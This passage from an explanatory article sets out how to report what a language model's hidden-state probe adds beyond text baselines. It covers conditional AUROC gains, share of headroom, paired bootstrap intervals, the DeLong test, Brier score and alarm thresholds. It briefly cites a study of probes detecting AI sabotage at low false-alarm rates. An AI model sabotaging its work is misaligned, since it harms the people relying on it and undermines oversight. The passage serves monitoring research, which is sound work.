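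Di Cicco's stricter comparison is still useful because subtracting a straight line may leave some information about length behind. Suppose one number in the hidden state is high for prompts of middling length and low for very short or long ones. A straight line can't fit that pattern, so the adjusted number still depends on length. If the model also succeeds most often on middling prompts, the probe can use this leftover information to predict success. But Di Cicco tried a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network on length alone, and none scored above 0.657, so leftover information about length can't account for a score of 0.842.

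Residualisation can also remove too much. If harder programming tasks tend to have longer descriptions, a number that tracks difficulty will rise with length, and subtracting the line will also remove part of the difficulty signal. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), which removes information about speech sounds from the hidden states of speech models, warns that some of the targeted information may survive and other information may be lost. The 0.039 drop is therefore only a rough measure of how much the probe relied on length.

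A bigger limitation is that prompt length captures little about a programming task. It leaves out the topic, the wording and the kind of algorithm required. Di Cicco also didn't test the tasks' difficulty grades (easy, medium or hard) as a predictor. The coding results of Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a TF-IDF classifier could be a much stronger baseline and leave far less for Di Cicco's probe to add. Di Cicco's study shows that the probe detects more than prompt length, but not whether it detects more than what is obvious from the text.

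A fuller version would remove many features at once. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to predict a model's hidden states from 300-dimensional static word embeddings, then probes the part of the hidden states that the regression doesn't predict. One control removes a random part of the hidden state that accounts for the same amount of variance as the predicted part, to check whether any removal of that size would have hurt the probe. A second control repeats the procedure with embeddings assigned to the wrong items, to check that the effect depends on each item having its own embedding.

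That approach would be difficult with as few tasks as Di Cicco had. An unpenalised regression with more word counts than training tasks could reproduce every number in the hidden state exactly, leaving nothing to probe. Ridge regression avoids this, but the result would depend heavily on the penalty's size. Stacking is easier. A researcher could fit one classifier to the words of each task, another to its length and difficulty grade, and a third to the first next-token distribution, then measure how much adding the probe's score improves their combined predictions.

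## Reporting the gain

A conditional gain of 0.075 is hard to judge without knowing what information the baseline had and how much the gain would vary on other questions. Papers often omit these details. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,875 studies that compared predictive models and found that 54% did not clearly apply a statistical test or give a confidence interval.

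The table shows what a paper on a probe should report. It continues the invented example of predicting whether a model's answers are correct, and adds the scores of predictors that combine the baseline features with the hidden state. The model answered half of the 800 test questions correctly.

| | Before the output | After the output |
|---|---|---|
| Probed position | last prompt token, layer 18 | last answer token, layer 18 |
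| Baseline's information set | prompt | prompt and answer |
| Baseline score (AUROC) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Standalone score of the probe | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Combined score | 0.775 | 0.865 |
| Conditional gain | +0.075 | +0.045 |
| 95% interval on the gain | 0.053 to 0.097 | 0.027 to 0.063 |

The row on information matters as much as the scores because it shows that neither baseline had the model's logits, which might account for some of each gain. The paper should also state how the researchers chose the layer and fitted the baselines.

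### Four ways to express one result

| Measure | Calculation | Before the output | After the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over chance | probe − 0.5 | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Head-to-head difference | probe − baseline | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Conditional gain | combined − baseline | +0.075 | +0.045 |
| Share of headroom | conditional gain ÷ (1 − baseline) | 25% | 25% |

The gain over chance includes performance that the baseline already achieves, so it overstates what the hidden state contributes. This gain rises from 0.26 before the output to 0.35 after it, mostly because the answer makes errors easier for any predictor to detect.

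The head-to-head difference suits someone who will install either the probe or the baseline, but here it understates what the hidden state adds.

The conditional gain avoids this problem, but it depends on the headroom, which is the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. The headroom is 0.30 before the output and 0.18 after it. The hidden state closes a quarter of the headroom in both cases, so the gain is smaller after the output.

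The share of headroom is a form of error reduction:

share = 1 − (1 − combined) / (1 − baseline)

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used a formula of this kind for probes that predict a city's coordinates from its name. They divided each probe's average error in kilometres by the error of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a small neural network as the probe, the error reduction was 0.585 for the states of the language model BERT-large and 0.666 for static word vectors. The shuffled control only represents chance, so an error reduction can look large even when a simpler input does better.

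The share of headroom can also mislead when the baseline is nearly perfect. Going from 0.990 to 0.995 closes half the headroom but puts only 5 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. In Li, Ma and Wang's cybersecurity tests, the baseline had almost solved open recall. Qwen's conditional gain was 18 times as large on multiple choice as on open recall, but the shares of headroom were similar, at 16% for multiple choice and 14% for open recall.

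Before the output, some headroom may also be out of reach if the model samples its answers at random.

### Why AUROC moves little when the baseline is strong

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new marker improves a model that uses the known risk factors. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, predicted deaths within 30 days among 8,635 patients with heart failure. The new marker was whether a doctor had described the patient as frail. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.641 for a model based on age alone, but only from 0.753 to 0.754 for a score based on ten patient characteristics.

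The fuller score may already have covered much of what frailty indicates. But AUROC gains shrink even for a marker that is unrelated to the existing ones. Suppose a predictor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. Then

AUROC = Φ(√(D/2))

where D is the squared distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An independent marker adds the same amount to D whatever the baseline. But Φ flattens as it approaches 1, so the same addition raises the AUROC less.

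*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) simulates a marker that adds 0.36 to D. The third row below shows this case, and the other rows apply the formula to different baselines.

| Baseline AUROC | With the marker | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.164 | 33% |
| 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 17% |
| 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.020 | 13% |
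| 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 11% |

The marker is equally informative in every row, but both the gain and the share of headroom fall. The equal shares of 25% in the invented example therefore don't show that the hidden state adds equally strong evidence before and after the output. Under the same assumptions, an independent marker would need an AUROC of 0.71 alone to produce the first gain and 0.73 to produce the second. So the hidden state adds less after the output when measured by conditional gain, the same when measured by share of headroom, and slightly more when measured by the AUROC of an equivalent marker. If a paper reports all the underlying scores, readers can make whichever comparison they need.

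### The paired bootstrap

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the gain would vary with a different set of test questions:

1. Train the baseline and the combined predictor, fix them, and score every case in the test set.
2. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Each time a question comes up, include all its cases, such as several sampled answers or rewritten versions.
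4. Compute both AUROCs on this one sample and subtract.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of the 95% interval.

Skipping the third step makes the interval too narrow, because cases from one question resemble each other. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals from 200 groups of four. Resampling whole groups gave intervals 11–27% wider than resampling individual pairs.

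The fourth step makes the bootstrap paired. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also applies each random draw to every method under comparison.

In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) resampled whole pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same evidence but concern different causal claims, and a predictor solves the pair only if it classifies both correctly. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state solved 21 of 49 pairs. A classifier fitted to the model's logits for the four possible labels solved 8, and no text baseline solved more than 4.

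These counts allow a rough check with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one predictor gets right and the other gets wrong. The evidence for the probe is weakest if the two predictors solved none of the same pairs, with 21 for the probe and 8 for the other predictor. Even then, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs McNemar's test and returns a bootstrap interval for the mean difference per case. This interval suits accuracy or log loss. AUROC depends on comparisons between cases, so it has to be recalculated on every bootstrap sample, as in step 4.

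### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a difference

Two scores can differ even when their separate intervals overlap, though some papers treat any overlap as a sign that they don't. In the invented post-output comparison, the baseline's interval is about 0.79 to 0.85 and the combined predictor's is 0.84 to 0.89. These overlap, but the interval on the gain is well above zero.

The standard error of a difference between two scores is

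s = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the scores (here 0.015 and 0.013) and ρ is the correlation between them from one test set to another. If the scores came from unrelated test sets, ρ would be zero and s would be 0.020. The interval on the gain would then run from 0.006 to 0.084, which already excludes zero. The separate intervals overlap because they allow for the baseline's score being far too low while the combined score is far too high, and both errors seldom happen together.

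Pairing narrows the interval further. Both predictors are tested on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and barely changes the difference. The example assumes a correlation of 0.8, which reduces s to 0.009 and gives the interval of 0.027 to 0.063 in the first table.

Separate 95% intervals that don't overlap indicate a difference, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, points out. If they overlap, there may or may not be a difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the paired difference with its own standard error and interval, plus the correlation between the scores. The interval's formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for test sets of fewer than a few hundred questions.

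The bootstrap described here also treats the trained predictors as fixed, so it doesn't show how the gain would change with other training data. Cross-validation varies the training data, but the results from different folds aren't independent because their training sets overlap. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, a paired t-test across ten folds found a difference between equally good models 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised the false positive rate to 77%.

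Di Cicco's 50 random splits, each with 20% of the tasks held out, also give correlated results. A common correction assumes that this correlation equals the share of data held out, which would make the standard error of the average almost four times as large as if the results were treated as independent. Zeng and colleagues consider this correction reasonable but prefer their own test, SHARP, which runs cross-validation separately in two random halves of the data.

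### The DeLong test and nested models

Many papers test a difference in AUROC with the DeLong test, which divides the difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Conditional gains need more care because the models are nested, meaning the combined predictor has all the baseline's features plus the new ones.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated groups of 500 patients. They fitted models with and without a new marker, then compared the models on the same patients with the DeLong test. When the marker was useless, the test found a gain in at most 0.6% of runs, although its nominal false-positive rate was 5%. When the marker was weak but real, the test detected the gain in 10–29% of runs. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the marker improves the model's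 fit, detected it in 60–74%.

*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) gives two reasons for the failure. The DeLong test assumes that a useless marker will lower the AUROC as often as it raises it. But the marker's sign is fitted to the data, so the AUROC usually rises. The test also assumes that patients' scores are independent, but each score depends on weights fitted to all the patients.

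Chen and colleagues reply that Vickers and colleagues misused the test, which was meant for comparing two fixed predictors on an independent test set. In simulations under those conditions, Chen and colleagues found false-positive rates close to 5%. They add that the test then assesses whether the two trained predictors perform equally well, not whether the marker carries any information. A useless marker can still change performance, because a small fitted weight on it adds noise to the score and lowers the AUROC on new patients, as Seshan and colleagues point out.

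This problem is extreme in probing studies because they add thousands of numbers at once. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't solve it, since a model with more numbers than training cases can fit the labels perfectly. Even with 16 markers and 90 patients, Chen and colleagues found that the test gave a significant result for a useless marker 10% of the time.

A paired bootstrap on held-out questions is the practical choice for a probe. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, compared several intervals for the gain from a new marker and recommended the percentile bootstrap as a default. When the marker was useless, the interval contained the true gain more than 95% of the time, so it was conservative.

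### Log loss, Brier score and false alarms

Adding a hidden state can improve a predictor's ranking while making its probabilities worse, so a paper should report log loss as well as AUROC. Another option is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the first worked example, which has six answers, the Brier score is 0.19 for the original scores, 0.27 for the pushed-up scores, and 0.25 for predicting 0.5 every time.

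Log loss penalizes overconfidence more severely than the Brier score does. If a predictor gives a wrong answer a 99.9% chance of being correct, that case adds 6.9 to the log loss before averaging, but almost 1 to the Brier score, where 1 is the maximum. If the hidden state improves the Brier score and worsens the log loss, the likely cause is a few overconfident mistakes.

Percentage improvements in different measures are not comparable. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new marker raises the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.841, or 2.3%, and a rescaled Brier score, on which higher is better, from 0.306 to 0.344, or 12.4%. Part of this difference arises because chance performance is 0.5 for the AUROC but zero for the rescaled Brier score. Doubling the AUROC and subtracting one puts chance at zero, and the improvement becomes 6.1%.

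When a probe is used as an alarm, the most useful figure is often the share of positive cases it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The researcher uses separate data to set each predictor's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of negative cases, then reports the share of positive test cases each predictor flags and its false-alarm rate on the test set, which may not be exactly 1%.

Reporting the detection rate at a low false positive rate can show differences that AUROC doesn't, as in the sabotage study by Hollinsworth and colleagues. Estimating it requires many negative cases. With 400, a 1% false positive rate means four false alarms, so a single odd case can noticeably shift the threshold.

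The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, gives a rule for predictors with accurate probabilities. If missing a case is t times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + t). For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is a probability of 1%.

### Three faulty sentences and their corrections

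| Faulty | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "The probe's AUROC is 0.26 above chance, so the hidden state adds a great deal of information about correctness." | "Adding the hidden state at the last prompt token to a fitted prompt classifier raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.775, a gain of 0.075 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.097)." |
| "Our probe on the finished answer beats a text classifier by 0.15." | "The probe scores 0.85, and a classifier that reads the same prompt and answer scores 0.82. Together they reach 0.865, a gain of 0.045 over the classifier (95% interval 0.027 to 0.063)." |
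| "The gain of 0.03 was not significant (95% interval −0.03 to 0.09), so the hidden state contains no added information." | "There is no clear evidence of a gain. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.09." |

The first faulty sentence has no baseline, and the baseline in the second is a classifier that receives only the prompt. The third is wrong because a lack of evidence for a gain is not evidence that the gain is zero. The interval may be wide because the test set was too small.

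To argue that a gain is negligible, a researcher should decide beforehand on the smallest gain that would matter and check whether the whole interval lies below it. Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, suggest that a costly marker should have to show a larger gain than a cheap one. A probe needs little extra computation, so even a small gain may be worth having if the hidden states are accessible.

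Suppose the smallest gain that matters is 0.02. *Hidden metabolic obesity phenotypes and risk of incident type 2 diabetes* reports that adding information about fatty liver to a diabetes model improved its AUROC by 0.0067, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0181. In Mishra, Sharma and Kumar's physics study, the interval for the difference between the probe and the fitted entropy baseline was −0.074 to 0.141. Both intervals include zero. The first gives good grounds for dismissing a gain of 0.02 because it ends below that value, but the second is compatible with a gain seven times as large.

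Even a narrow interval around zero for the gain would show only that this probe adds little to this baseline, which doesn't justify reporting "no added information".
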